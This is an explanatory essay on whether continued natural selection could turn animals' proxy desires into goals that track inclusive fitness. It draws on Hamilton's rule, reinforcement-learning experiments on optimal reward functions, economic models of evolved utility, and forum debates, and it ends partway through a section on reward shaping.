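# Could natural selection give learning agents goals that track inclusive fitness?

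## Selection, learned behaviour and what it means for a goal to track fitness

Through natural selection, heritable traits spread because their bearers leave more descendants than other individuals do. These traits include desires. Animals inherit hunger, lust and attachment to offspring because, in most past environments, individuals with these desires left more surviving descendants than they would have without them. Yet hunger is a desire for food and lust is a desire for sex, and neither is a desire for descendants. Some animals, humans above all, can also plan. If selection kept reworking the desires of these planning animals, would their goals eventually track genetic fitness itself, or would selection stop short of that? The answer depends largely on what counts as tracking, which depends in turn on what selection favours and on how an inherited desire steers what an animal learns.

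### What selection favours

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes one of Darwin's examples, a population of wolves in which those with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and starve less often. If their pups inherit the long legs, long-legged wolves make up a growing share of later generations. Many rounds of this process, each adding a slight improvement, can turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

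Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the argument for natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Selection requires neither foresight nor scarcity. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. Philosophers have since found awkward cases, such as populations that meet all three conditions and yet stay at an equilibrium, but the conditions fit ordinary cases. A disposition to enjoy something can be one of the heritable differences, just as leg length can.

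Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, pointed out that a gene for parental care spreads because each offspring has a one-half chance of carrying a copy of it. A full sibling has the same chance, so a gene for helping siblings could spread too. Counting only an animal's own offspring misses this effect. Hamilton therefore defined inclusive fitness as an individual's effect on the reproduction of its genes, through its own offspring and, weighted by relatedness, through relatives. The weight, *r*, is the fraction of a relative's genes expected to match the individual's own through common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings, 1/8 for cousins and 1 for clones.

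Hamilton's rule states when selection favours a costly act of help. If the act costs the helper *c* offspring and gives the relative *b* extra offspring, a heritable tendency to perform it spreads when

*rb* > *c*

Suppose a bird gives up one chick of its own (*c* = 1) so that a full sister can raise three extra chicks (*b* = 3). With *r* = 1/2, *rb* is 1.5, which is more than 1, so selection favours the tendency. If the bird gives the same help to a half-sister (*r* = 1/4), *rb* is only 0.75 and selection works against it. Hamilton's own example was the alarm call, which makes the caller slightly easier for a predator to notice but gives a neighbour that had not seen the danger much more safety than the caller loses.

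This sum must count each offspring only once. In *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, Wild and West (2026) illustrate the error of double counting with a gene that makes full siblings help one another. If *b* = 1.5 and *c* = 1 in their formulas, the help an altruist gives is worth 0.75 after weighting, and the help it can expect from siblings with the same gene is worth another 0.75. Counting both gives a net gain of 0.5, which wrongly implies that altruism will spread. The correct sum leaves out the help received and comes to −0.25, so selection removes the gene. This is why Hamilton's definition credits an individual with the effects it causes in its relatives and excludes the help or harm its neighbours do to it. *The inclusive fitness controversy* records that theorists still disagree about whether inclusive fitness belongs to an individual, a trait or a lineage.

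In Hamilton's model, genotype alone determines behaviour. The organisms end up acting as though they were trying to maximise their inclusive fitness, though they do not calculate it. Wild and West use the same "as if" wording for real organisms, and they call even that an approximation. Hamilton's rule does not settle whether any animal *wants* inclusive fitness.

### Reward and learned value

Many animals learn, so their genes fix their behaviour less tightly. Researchers usually model this learning formally with reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that borrowed its central idea from the psychology of animal learning. A reward function assigns a number to each situation an agent meets, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. The theory does not explain where the reward function comes from. Singh, Lewis and colleagues stress in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement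 Learning* that an animal's reward comes from inside the animal. Its own brain produces the signal that makes food rewarding, so heredity can alter that signal.

Reward often arrives too late to guide the acts that led to it. A rat in a maze gets nothing at the turnings and something only at the end. Learning methods get round this by estimating values, where the value of an act is the total future reward that the agent can expect after it, with later reward counting for a little less. In Q-learning, the method that Singh and colleagues gave their simulated agents, the agent corrects its estimate *Q* for an act after each step:

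new *Q* = (1 − α) × old *Q* + α × (reward + γ × best *Q* in the next situation)

Here α is the learning rate and γ, slightly below 1, is the discount on later reward. Suppose a maze takes two steps, and only the second brings a reward, food with a value of 1, which ends the run. All estimates start at zero, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.99. After one run the estimate is 0.5 for the second step and still zero for the first. The estimate for the first step rises to about 0.25 after two runs and about 0.5 after three, although that step never brings a reward itself, because value spreads back from the step that reaches the food.

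In this example, the food is a primary reward and the turning has become a secondary one. Evolution fixes an animal's primary rewards, while the animal learns to treat secondary rewards as signs that primary reward is coming. A base desire is an inherited disposition to find certain events rewarding, so it is the biological counterpart of a primary reward.

Experiments can distinguish primary rewards from secondary ones. A secondary reward stops motivating behaviour unless the primary reward still follows it occasionally. The chance to explore keeps motivating behaviour without this, and children start exploring so soon after birth that they have had little opportunity to learn that it leads to food or comfort. Singh and colleagues consider this good evidence that curiosity is primary, and they think selection probably built it in because exploring contributed to reproductive success. So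 base desires extend well beyond the obvious bodily needs.

### Two nested searches

Two searches therefore run at once, one inside the other. Across generations, selection alters the reward function, because animals whose base desires lead them to learn useful behaviour leave more descendants. Within a life, learning alters behaviour, and it does so in whatever direction brings that animal more reward. Singh and colleagues write the outer search as the problem of finding the reward function that maximises

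E[*F*(*h*)]

where *h* is the whole history of an agent that learns with that reward function in some environment, *F*(*h*) is the fitness that the agent achieves over that history, and E is the average over many such lives and over the range of environments that the agents may face. The outer search depends on *F* alone. The learning agent never receives *F*; it receives only its reward. The two could coincide. If fitness were simply the number of children, a reward function that gave 1 at the birth of each child and 0 at all other times would hand the agent its fitness as its reward. (Inclusive fitness would need further terms for relatives.) That is one candidate among a great many, however, and the outer search will keep it only if agents that learn from it do better than agents that learn from something else.

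Singh and colleagues suggest that selection should shape the reward function to reflect what holds across all of a species' environments, while learning should shape an animal's values to reflect the particular environment it finds itself in. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) illustrates this with a simulated creature on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The creature gains fitness only when it is not hungry, and it cannot eat while it is thirsty. Every creature needs water, but the corners that hold food and water change from one creature's world to the next. Out of 3,240 reward functions, the best one made being hungry and thirsty worse than being hungry alone, although relief from thirst adds nothing directly to fitness. Each creature still had to learn where the water was.

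The experimenters in the simulation tried every reward function on their list, whereas natural selection can only act on the variants that mutation and recombination happen to produce from existing animals.

Thirst in that grid world is a proxy desire, which is a base desire for something that usually raised fitness in past environments, not for fitness itself. The standard human examples are the desires for sweetness and sex. How much a proxy desire raises fitness depends on the environment, and a mismatch is a change of environment after which the desire no longer raises fitness as it did. A taste for sweet things led human ancestors to ripe fruit, but where refined sugar is cheap, the same taste contributes to tooth decay and diabetes.

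### Planners and their goals

An animal can learn by trial and error without predicting the consequences of its acts, but a planner uses such predictions to choose what to do. A chimpanzee that picks and trims a stem before walking to a termite nest is probably planning, since the stem is useless until the chimpanzee gets there.

An agent that plans can have both final goals, which it wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues only as a means. Singh and colleagues cite a finding that monkeys will press a bar for the chance to look out of a window. Pressing the bar is an instrumental goal, but looking out seems to be a final one, because the monkeys get nothing further from it. Selection may well have favoured curious monkeys because curiosity helped their ancestors to find food and escape routes, but that history does not make food the monkey's goal when it looks out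 of the window.

### Three readings of "a goal that tracks fitness"

In *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, Schulz (2014) discusses the theorist William Cooper's description of an organism's preferences as "internal constructs that tend to track fitness". On a fairly exact reading, preferences track fitness when they rank an animal's options in the same order as the options' effects on its fitness. Schulz accepts that some agreement of this kind is common, but adds that it may be weak in a cultural species like ours, where a liking for what is popular or entertaining can spread even if it does harm.

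Two rankings can agree over a narrow range of circumstances or a wide one, and they can agree for quite different reasons. So the phrase "a goal that tracks fitness" has at least these readings:

- Behaviour that raised fitness in past environments. The animal does what paid off for its ancestors, and nothing follows about what it wants or about whether the behaviour still pays.
- Desires for outcomes close to fitness, such as surviving children and thriving kin. An animal with these desires can adjust its behaviour when the environment changes, so they keep working where a fixed habit would fail.
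- An explicit fitness goal, meaning a final goal whose content is inclusive fitness itself.

Three hypothetical songbirds illustrate the three readings. The first only repeats ancestral behaviour, the second wants its own young to survive, and the third wants inclusive fitness. In a wood without cuckoos, all three feed the chicks in their nests, and an observer could not tell them apart. If a cuckoo lays an egg in each nest, the first bird feeds any chick that opens its mouth for food and so raises the cuckoo, as many real songbirds do. The other two throw the cuckoo out as soon as they can tell it from their own young. If one of their own chicks turned out to be sterile, the second bird would keep feeding it, but the third would stop unless the chick could help to raise relatives.

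The readings differ partly in degree. Singh and colleagues describe a continuum in how directly a rewarding behaviour affects evolutionary success, and a desire for surviving children is nearer the direct end than a taste for sugar. But to have fitness as its goal, an animal must also be able to represent inclusive fitness in some form and treat everything else, including its own children, as a means to it.

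Many disputes about whether evolution has produced such goals, or could, depend on which reading a writer has in mind. The online discussion *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?* is about the fitness goal. It opens with a path from the first replicators, through animals that learn from reward, to planners whose only goal is to maximise inclusive genetic fitness. One commenter tries to picture people like this. They might still make art or study philosophy if it helped them to find mates, but they would not enjoy it for its own sake and would stop if they discovered that it did not maximise reproduction. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, by contrast, measures evolution's success by something like the number of gene copies. A high count is good evidence that human behaviour has served human genes, but the count could be high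 even if nobody wanted gene copies. Someone who points to the size of the human population may therefore not be disagreeing with someone who points out that few people care about their gene count.

### Local optima and plateaus

Whether selection could take a population from proxy desires to a fitness goal depends partly on the intermediate stages. Schulz contrasts selection with an ideal chooser, who compares all the available options and takes the best. Selection arrives at a trait through successive small improvements to an existing one, so it need not reach the fittest trait overall. Similarly, where animals harm their neighbours, Hamilton could show only that selection moves a population roughly towards a local maximum of average inclusive fitness, and that it may overshoot.

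A local optimum is a design that every small heritable change makes worse, although a better design exists further away. The textbook example is the wiring of the vertebrate eye. Nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which creates a blind spot. An octopus has no blind spot because its fibres leave from the back of the retina. Biologists usually suppose that intermediate eyes would see worse than either design, so selection cannot take a vertebrate from one to the other in small steps.

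A plateau is a region of designs with equal or nearly equal fitness, so selection doesn't push a population across it in any particular direction. DNA has many plateaus. For example, several three-letter sequences can code for the same amino acid, so a mutation from one to another leaves the protein unchanged and usually makes little or no difference to reproduction. One version then spreads by chance. Given enough time, a population can drift off a plateau this way without losing fitness, whereas a population at a local optimum has to pass through worse designs or make a large jump to leave it.

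## The view that continued selection would produce a fitness goal

On one view, proxy desires are temporary. Selection has already turned simple replicators into animals that plan, and if it kept changing their desires, it would eventually produce planners that want only inclusive fitness. *Could evolution produce something truly aligned with its own optimization standards?*, a January 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls this outcome conceivable if evolution continues "undisturbed". In a reply, the poster explains that "undisturbed" means humans keep evolving genetically and never modify themselves in a way that makes this impossible, for instance by becoming emulations.

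The post grew out of *Thou Art Godshatter*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI. The essay mainly explains why humans do not have a fitness goal, but it grants that an animal whose only final goal is reproduction is possible in principle. Yudkowsky argues that such an animal would eat even without a drive to eat, because it would know that starving prevents reproduction. This is his reply to people who object that it would starve. He argues similarly that the animal would not need curiosity. It would explore even with no specific reason to expect useful knowledge, if it knew that ancestors who explored this way left more descendants. A fitness goal could therefore replace every proxy desire, provided that the animal knew enough.

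### The steps and what each one needs

The post describes a path from the first replicators to brains, then to base desires, then to planners whose goals diverge from fitness, and finally to planners whose desires selection has reworked to match fitness. At that point, selection cannot improve the goals further. The post gives this path in a single line and does not explain how selection would produce each step. Each step requires heritable differences of the right kind, and those differences must give some animals an advantage over others.

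For brains, the differences were in cells that carry signals between parts of the body. An animal that could sense food on its left and turn left ate more than one that drifted.

For base desires, brains differed in which events they treated as rewarding, and the advantage came from bridging the long delay between an action and its effect on reproduction. In Yudkowsky's example, an animal eats sugary food in the autumn, stores fat, survives the winter, mates in the spring and has young in the summer. No early brain could have predicted this chain. But if apples taste good, the animal only has to learn how to get more of them, and it still ends up having young.

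For planning to evolve, brains had to vary in how far ahead they could predict. Selection favored better prediction because it brought animals more of the food, sex and status they already wanted. Yudkowsky considers this a fairly simple change, since it left the old rewards in place. Because those rewards remained, the first planners had goals that diverged from fitness. A planner can find ways to get a reward without reproducing, such as contraception, and a better planner can find more of them. This supports the view that continued selection would produce a fitness goal, because a proxy desire can reduce fitness more as planning improves, which makes replacing it more advantageous.

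Whether the view is right depends on the fifth stage, in which selection changes the planners' desires. Planners would have to differ genetically in their final goals, such as how much they valued surviving descendants compared with comfort or status. These differences would matter only when the goals conflicted. For example, two women might both have contraception and enjoy sex, but one has no particular wish for descendants and has one child, while the other wants descendants for their own sake and has three. If the wish for descendants is heritable, it becomes more common. Selection could then act in the same way on how much planners valued nieces and cousins, and on every remaining desire that sometimes led them to leave fewer descendants than they could have.

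According to Yudkowsky, continued selection would produce agents that ate because they had concluded that they needed food to reproduce, whatever it tasted like. They would give up sweets if sweets became harmful. Women past menopause would look after their grandchildren until they were too ill to be of net help, and would then end their own lives.

Once a planner had inclusive fitness as its only final goal, no change to its goals could help it, because any other goal would sometimes make it choose an act that it expected to lower its fitness. Selection would still improve its eyesight, immune system and predictions. The poster describes this end point as a global optimum, "or at least a very steep local optimum".

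### Would instinct outcompete reasoning?

A commenter on the post doubts that continued selection would lead people to plan how to maximise reproduction. Working out what maximises it takes time that they could spend looking for mates. The commenter suggests that, after long enough, people might do the best thing by instinct, because those with the right instincts had outcompeted those who stopped to think. Selection would then have produced behaviour that raises fitness without producing a fitness goal.

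The poster replies that instincts are only rules of thumb and could not outperform a sufficiently smart agent reasoning from scratch in a sufficiently complicated environment. But the commenter had already suggested that, for humans, the most important part of the environment may be other people. If everyone settled on the best strategy and anyone who tried something else did worse, the environment would stop changing, and people who followed the strategy by instinct would beat those who had to work it out. The poster finds this plausible but has no firm opinion.

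So the dispute depends on how quickly the environment changes and how much brainpower thinking takes. A commenter on another post, *genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, argues that for most of human evolution, explicit fitness-maximisers would have done worse than actual humans. With the brainpower humans could sustain, they would have made too many mistakes, and having some of the right answers built in worked better. The poster could accept this argument about the past and still expect reasoning to work better later, among smarter animals. None of these commenters offers a model showing how good the reasoning has to be.

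### When is it best to want only success?

The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) supply such a model in *Information, evolution and utility*. They ask why people want anything besides successful descendants if only descendants count in evolution.

Their agent makes one decision, which is whether to accept or reject an option. The option might be a meal that a jealous rival is guarding, and success might be surviving long enough to reproduce. The agent succeeds with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects, so the true gain from accepting is

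∆ = *p* − *q*

The agent cannot see *p* or *q*. It receives a noisy signal about each, turns the signals into estimates with an inherited rule, and subtracts one estimate from the other to get δ, its estimate of the gain. Success is worth 1 to the agent and failure is worth 0. It may also have an inherited liking, *y*, for the act of accepting, such as the pleasure of eating. It accepts when

*y* + δ > 0

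An agent with *y* = 0 eats only because it believes that eating will help it succeed. This motive is the model's nearest equivalent to a fitness goal, although it leaves out relatives. An agent with a positive *y* also eats because it likes eating, which makes *y* a base desire.

Suppose such an agent faces two decisions. Accepting the first option would raise its chance of success by 0.05, but it estimates a change of −0.02, so with *y* = 0 it wrongly refuses. Accepting the second would lower its chance by 0.01, and it estimates no change, so with *y* = 0 it rightly refuses. Any liking above 0.02 makes it accept both, which is right in the first case and wrong in the second. If the decisions are equally common, selection favours the liking, because the gain of 0.05 outweighs the loss of 0.01. If the second is more than five times as common as the first, selection works against the liking.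 An agent with accurate estimates gets both decisions right with *y* = 0, and a liking above 0.02 would only make it wrongly accept the second option.

A liking of 0.01 would make the agent get the second decision wrong and still get the first wrong. So if these were the only two decisions, selection could not build up the liking from zero in small steps. Samuelson and Swinkels exclude cases like this by assuming that the average true gain never falls as the agent's estimate rises. Under that assumption, fitness has a single peak as *y* varies, and selection can reach it through small changes.

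Their main result is that the best liking satisfies

E[∆ | δ = −*y*] = 0

The left-hand side is the average true gain when the agent is exactly undecided. The best liking therefore makes the agent undecided at the point where accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. So *y* = 0 is best when an estimate of zero goes with an average true gain of zero. Flawless processing of the signals guarantees this. Flawed processing meets this condition only if its errors happen to cancel out at an estimate of zero, so Samuelson and Swinkels say that *y* = 0 is best "if and generically only if" processing is flawless.

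For instance, if the average true gain is *a* + *b*δ, with *a* and *b* both positive, the best liking is *a*/*b*. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.5, it is 0.2. If the agent's estimates are less informative, so that *b* is only 0.1, the best liking is 1, and the agent should value the act as highly as success itself. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that the urge to blink is like this. People can put off blinking for only a few seconds, presumably because they seldom have reliable information that they would be better off not blinking. As the estimates become accurate, *a* approaches 0, *b* approaches 1 and the best liking approaches 0.

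Another of their examples shows how much an agent can gain from knowledge. The chance of success from accepting varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The chance from rejecting is always 1/3, but the agent doesn't know this and goes by a signal that is pure noise. Samuelson and Swinkels calculate that the best liking is 1/3. Their set-up implies the following overall chances of success:

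| | No liking (*y* = 0) | Liking of 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent relies on the useless signal | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| Agent knows that rejecting succeeds 1 time in 3 | 55.6% | 50.0% |

The liking makes up for less than half of what the agent loses through ignorance. The agent that does best in the table has the knowledge and wants only success. An agent with the knowledge and the old liking always accepts, so it does worse than an ignorant agent with the liking. Selection would therefore have to reduce the liking as the knowledge improved.

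This is good support for one part of the view. If planners came to predict the effects of their acts accurately, their likings for food or sex would become a handicap, and selection could weaken those likings gradually. Samuelson and Swinkels stress that evolution can easily make such changes, because they need only a mutation that makes an agent like steak slightly more or less. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) uses a different model and reaches the same conclusion about the ideal case, in which an agent that knew everything relevant would need to value only offspring.

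The model gives less support to the claim that the end point is a steep optimum. Suppose an agent's estimates are accurate and spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. A leftover liking of 0.2 makes it accept some options it should refuse, which lowers its success rate by 2 percentage points on average. A leftover liking of 0.02 lowers it by only 0.02 points, because it changes few decisions and those decisions hardly matter. Selection would remove strong likings quickly but act only very weakly on the last traces of them, which could easily persist by chance in a small population.

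### Why Samuelson and Swinkels expect likings to persist

The model's creators conclude that human information processing must be faulty, because humans have likings for acts such as eating. They do not predict that humans will evolve a fitness goal. They also explain why selection has not repaired the fault. If some individuals like carrots more than others do, selection can favour the right amount of liking, however complicated the link between carrots and reproduction is. To build in an understanding of that link, selection would have to give the brain knowledge of vitamin A, how it affects the body and how those effects influence reproduction, which takes far more trial and error. An individual cannot learn the link either, because nobody has enough children to discover which nutrients lead to healthy births.

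A more flexible rule for turning signals into estimates would help only up to a point. In the model, the agent must use the same rule for every signal. When Samuelson and Swinkels let the chance of success from rejecting differ between situations, each rule makes *y* = 0 best for only one value of that chance. In all other situations, selection favours a liking or an aversion. Real brains have more than one rule, but Samuelson and Swinkels think it obvious that these rules are still coarse compared with the variety of situations people meet. In a simulation of evolving motivation by Batali and Grundy, systematic distortions in how creatures represented their world could likewise make their behaviour more adaptive.

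Some errors are also very hard to correct by experience. Samuelson and Swinkels compare a swamp full of poisonous snakes with a poisonous mushroom. Suppose each crossing of the swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while each meal of the mushroom carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise makes the eater ill. A meal is then more dangerous than a crossing. But people who eat the mushroom usually get ill, realise their mistake and stop, whereas people who cross the swamp get no warning and keep crossing until a snake kills them. So selection should favour a fear of snakes that persists even when someone is told the swamp is safe.

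Further selection on desires can also make them more elaborate instead of bringing them closer to fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a hunter who has good information about the dangers of a particular hunt but poor information about the risk of a future famine. A hunter with a strong liking for steak would go on dangerous hunts, while one with a weak liking would pass up meat that was already there. A better design is a moderate liking combined with displeasure at leaving a visible steak uneaten. The displeasure does not affect the decision to hunt, so the hunter still makes that decision using good information about the dangers. Once the food is at hand, the displeasure leads the hunter to eat it despite having poor information about famine. On this account, temptation is an improvement that selection made to an existing desire without bringing it closer to a desire for descendants.

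*The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?* (Korb and Brumley, 2015) takes up the economists' claim that likings and the ability to predict fitness evolved together. The view that continued selection would produce a fitness goal needs a similar claim. Selection has to improve prediction while the likings are still useful, and prediction has to improve enough for the likings to become a burden.

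### Displacement by fitness-maximisers

Another argument for the view starts from a population in which some agents already have a fitness goal. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts fitness-maximisers with agents that spend part of their time and resources on things humans value for their own sake, such as art, play and friendship. If those pursuits do nothing for reproduction, the fitness-maximisers have more to spend on reproducing, so their share of the population grows each generation.

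Even a small reproductive advantage is enough for a fitness goal to spread. Suppose that one person in a million has such a goal, that all their descendants inherit it, and that people with the goal leave 1% more descendants per generation than everyone else. They would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, or roughly 35,000 years for humans. Bostrom distinguishes a shrinking share of the population from extinction. Agents with other aims could become a tiny minority while their numbers held steady or even rose, as long as total resources were growing.

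A talent for music or conversation can attract mates, so art and play may serve reproduction. Bostrom accepts that such displays may have been useful in the past, but sees no guarantee that they will stay useful, since ways of showing off the same qualities that take less effort might replace them. He also doesn't claim that agents with wider aims must be displaced. He argues that a globally coordinated policy could prevent this by changing incentives so that those agents no longer lost out.

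Much of Bostrom's discussion concerns uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. An upload could duplicate itself in far less time than it takes to raise a child, and could perhaps edit its own desires, so neither the wait for a suitable mutation nor the length of a generation would delay displacement. The LessWrong poster excludes emulations from the scenario, however, so only the general form of Bostrom's argument applies. Agents with a fitness goal should spread if they exist, reliably pass that goal to their offspring and predict well. Each of these conditions is a substantial assumption for animals that reproduce through genes.

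### What the view has to assume

To produce a fitness goal, selection needs heritable variation in wanting descendants as such. A heritable taste for sex, or for the company of small children, would not be enough, because either can raise birth rates without being a step towards a fitness goal. Samuelson and Swinkels do not show where the variation would come from. Their model assumes that an agent can already value success, and that mutations change both how much it values success and how much it likes the act. They make no assumptions about how those mutations arise. If an animal has no desire for success, weakening its hunger leaves it with less reason to eat and nothing to replace the hunger. Wanting one's own descendants would also be only part of a fitness goal, because inclusive fitness includes other relatives too.

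A fitness goal would raise the planners' fitness only if they could predict accurately in close decisions, where a small error changes what they do. The relevant facts are hard to learn. Samuelson and Swinkels cite an estimate that about 2% of random sexual encounters lead to a successful birth, and the figure varies with age and health. Yudkowsky thinks an agent setting out to maximise inclusive fitness without modern evolutionary theory would have failed badly. Biologists worked out much of that theory only in the last century, including why costly signals and the exchange of favours can increase fitness. If Yudkowsky is right, a mutation that produced a pure fitness goal in an early human would probably have died out with its bearer's family.

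Finally, selection would take a long time to produce a fitness goal. Yudkowsky writes that "maybe in a billion years of continued natural selection" humans would become fitness-maximisers. That is tens of thousands of times longer than the 35,000 years in the example above, but the example assumes that the right trait already exists. Most of the billion years would be needed for suitable variants to arise, each of which must improve on the one before it in the environment of its time.

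## The view that proxy desires serve fitness better than a fitness goal

Some economists and computer scientists think that proxy desires serve fitness better than a fitness goal would. An animal has a short life and incomplete knowledge of the world, and it has to learn much of what it does. Such an animal may leave more descendants by wanting food, sex and safety than by wanting descendants. If so, selection would keep refining those desires, and a mutant with a fitness goal would leave fewer descendants than its neighbours.

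### Births are too few to learn from

If births were an animal's only reward, each would come long after the acts that led to it, and there would be very few to learn from. Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, explains the second problem with a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers that give rewards at different, unknown rates. In his model the reward is food, and more food makes offspring arrive faster. An individual that judges the levers by food learns something from every pull. If it judges them by its own offspring, it has only a handful of births to learn from and will sometimes settle on the worse lever.

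Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, give an example. Option A produces two children with probability 2/3 and one child otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. Someone who doesn't know these probabilities tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more children and tosses a coin if they tie. A produces more children 4 times in 9 and the options tie 4 times in 9, so this person ends up with B one time in three. Each later choice then yields 1.56 children on average, against 1.67 for someone born with a preference for A. More trials reduce the error only slowly, and after five trials of each option the person still has a 14% chance of choosing B and already has about 15 children.

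A preference for A, like a liking for carrots, can spread without anybody knowing why A is better. Selection shapes this preference through births over many generations, and an individual whose only goal was to have children would start without any of that experience.

The preference helps only if A stays better for long enough, so a useful inherited desire must be for something whose value lasts. In Robson and Robalino's example, a forager can find out which valley has the most berries this year, but cannot easily find out how a balanced diet affects fertility. A forager that inherits a liking for variety can eat well without knowing the effect on fertility, and can still learn where the berries are. Robson gives the full bandit model in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), where a simple rule of thumb adapts to any unknown payouts if the individual values food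 according to the rate at which it produces offspring. Conversely, any rule that does best under all payouts must produce the same choices as that valuation would. The best desire in this model is therefore for food, but its strength at each level of consumption closely follows the effect on fitness.

Robson compares the problem of delay to chess. The program Deep Blue could not search to the end of most games, so it looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by which pieces were left and where they stood. Such scores can come from analyzing many complete games. A program that scored only checkmate would rate nearly all its opening moves as equal.

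### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues state the argument in a general form. They define the optimal reward function as the one, among all those an agent could have, that gives the highest average fitness, E[*F*(*h*)]. One candidate is the fitness-based reward function, whose total over a life equals the agent's fitness, so the optimal function can never do worse than it on average. Because this follows from the definition, experiments can only show when and why the optimal function does better.

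Their first experiment uses a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Two boxes sit in different corners, which vary from one simulated world to the next. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one time step to eat before the food escapes. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step, so it stays open for about ten steps on average. Each meal adds one to the agent's fitness and leaves the agent satiated for one step.

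The experimenters tried about 54,000 reward functions on agents that learned by Q-learning. Each function assigned a reward to every combination of hunger and box positions. For each one, the experimenters took the best result from a range of learning rates and exploration rates, so poor settings don't explain why the fitness-based functions lost. These are the two winners for lives of 10,000 steps:

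| Situation | Best reward function | Best fitness-based function |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Just eaten, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just eaten, one box not open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

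The best function rewards the agent for opening a box, before it has eaten anything. Agents with this function learned to run back and forth between the boxes, opening each and eating from it. Agents with the fitness-based function mostly waited beside one box until it closed. Running was the better policy because the trip between boxes took fewer than ten steps on average, which was shorter than the average wait for a box to close. The experimenters chose the closing probability to make running better, so the result shows that such an advantage is possible, but not how common it is.

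In a second version, lives lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so no agent could gain fitness in that time. The best reward function penalized hunger less when an agent was opening a box (−0.01) than in any other situation (−0.05), so the agents kept opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they already knew where the boxes were and how to open them. Singh and colleagues compare the first half of these lives to childhood play.

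The desire to open boxes could also be too strong. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the best function did, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

Two fitness-based reward functions can set the same goal and still differ in how well an agent learns from them. A simple version, with a reward for eating and zero for hunger, did much worse than the version in the table, which has a tiny penalty for hunger, even though both rank complete policies in the same way. The agent's value estimates start near zero, so the penalty makes actions it has already tried look worse than untried ones, and the agent explores more.

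### How the advantage depends on the agent's limits

The agents with the boxes learned by trial and error, but in another experiment by Singh and colleagues, the agent was a planner. After every step it updated its model of the world and calculated the best action according to that model. It lived on a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors, and there was always a worm at the end of one of them. When the agent ate the worm, a new one appeared in one of the other two corridors. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it, and its model didn't include where it had already looked.

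When rewarded only for eating, the planner ate 1.09 worms on average in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate 60.5. The planner did worse because its model predicted food in places where it had found food before, so it got stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not done recently in the same place. An agent with this function ate 408.7 worms because the reward for novelty kept it searching, even though its model was just as wrong about the food.

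Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested whether the advantage comes from such limits. They let the agent see the worm and varied how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, the agent needed to look eight steps ahead to foresee a meal. At each planning depth, they searched for the best mix of rewards for eating and novelty and compared it with a reward for eating alone.

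At planning depth zero, the reward made no difference because an agent that cannot plan moves at random. At depth eight or more, the agent rewarded only for eating behaved perfectly, so no other reward could improve on it. Between these depths, the reward for novelty helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits never gains from a reward that differs from the objective its designer judges it by. For animals, the corresponding objective is fitness.

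They also ran the version with hidden worms for longer and added an agent that kept track of the corridors it had already checked. This agent, which had the better model, ate one worm about every 9 steps. The agent with the faulty model and the taste for novelty ate one about every 13 steps. Novelty-seeking made up for most of the faulty model's disadvantage, but accurate knowledge was still better.

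The best desire depends on the agent's limitations. Another grid had a dark room in the middle, where the agent couldn't tell two squares apart. With a reward only for eating, the agent kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward function gave the agent an aversion to places where its predictions kept failing. With this aversion, the agent took the long way round and collected 99% as much food as it would have with the best policy the experimenters knew of. Even when roughly rounded, the same weights also worked well in a grid with a powerful fan in place of the dark room, so selection might not have to tune a desire like this very precisely.

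### Rewards that speed up learning without changing the goal

These experiments do not rule out a compromise, in which an agent keeps fitness as its goal and gets some extra rewards to help it learn. Designers of learning agents call this reward shaping. A poorly chosen extra reward can draw the agent away from the goal. If an agent in a corridor gets a point for each step towards the food and loses nothing for stepping back, it can collect points forever by pacing back and forth.

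Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of shaping to extra rewards that lack a particular form. The safe form starts from a potential, Φ, which is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The extra reward for moving from situation *s* to situation *s*′ is

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

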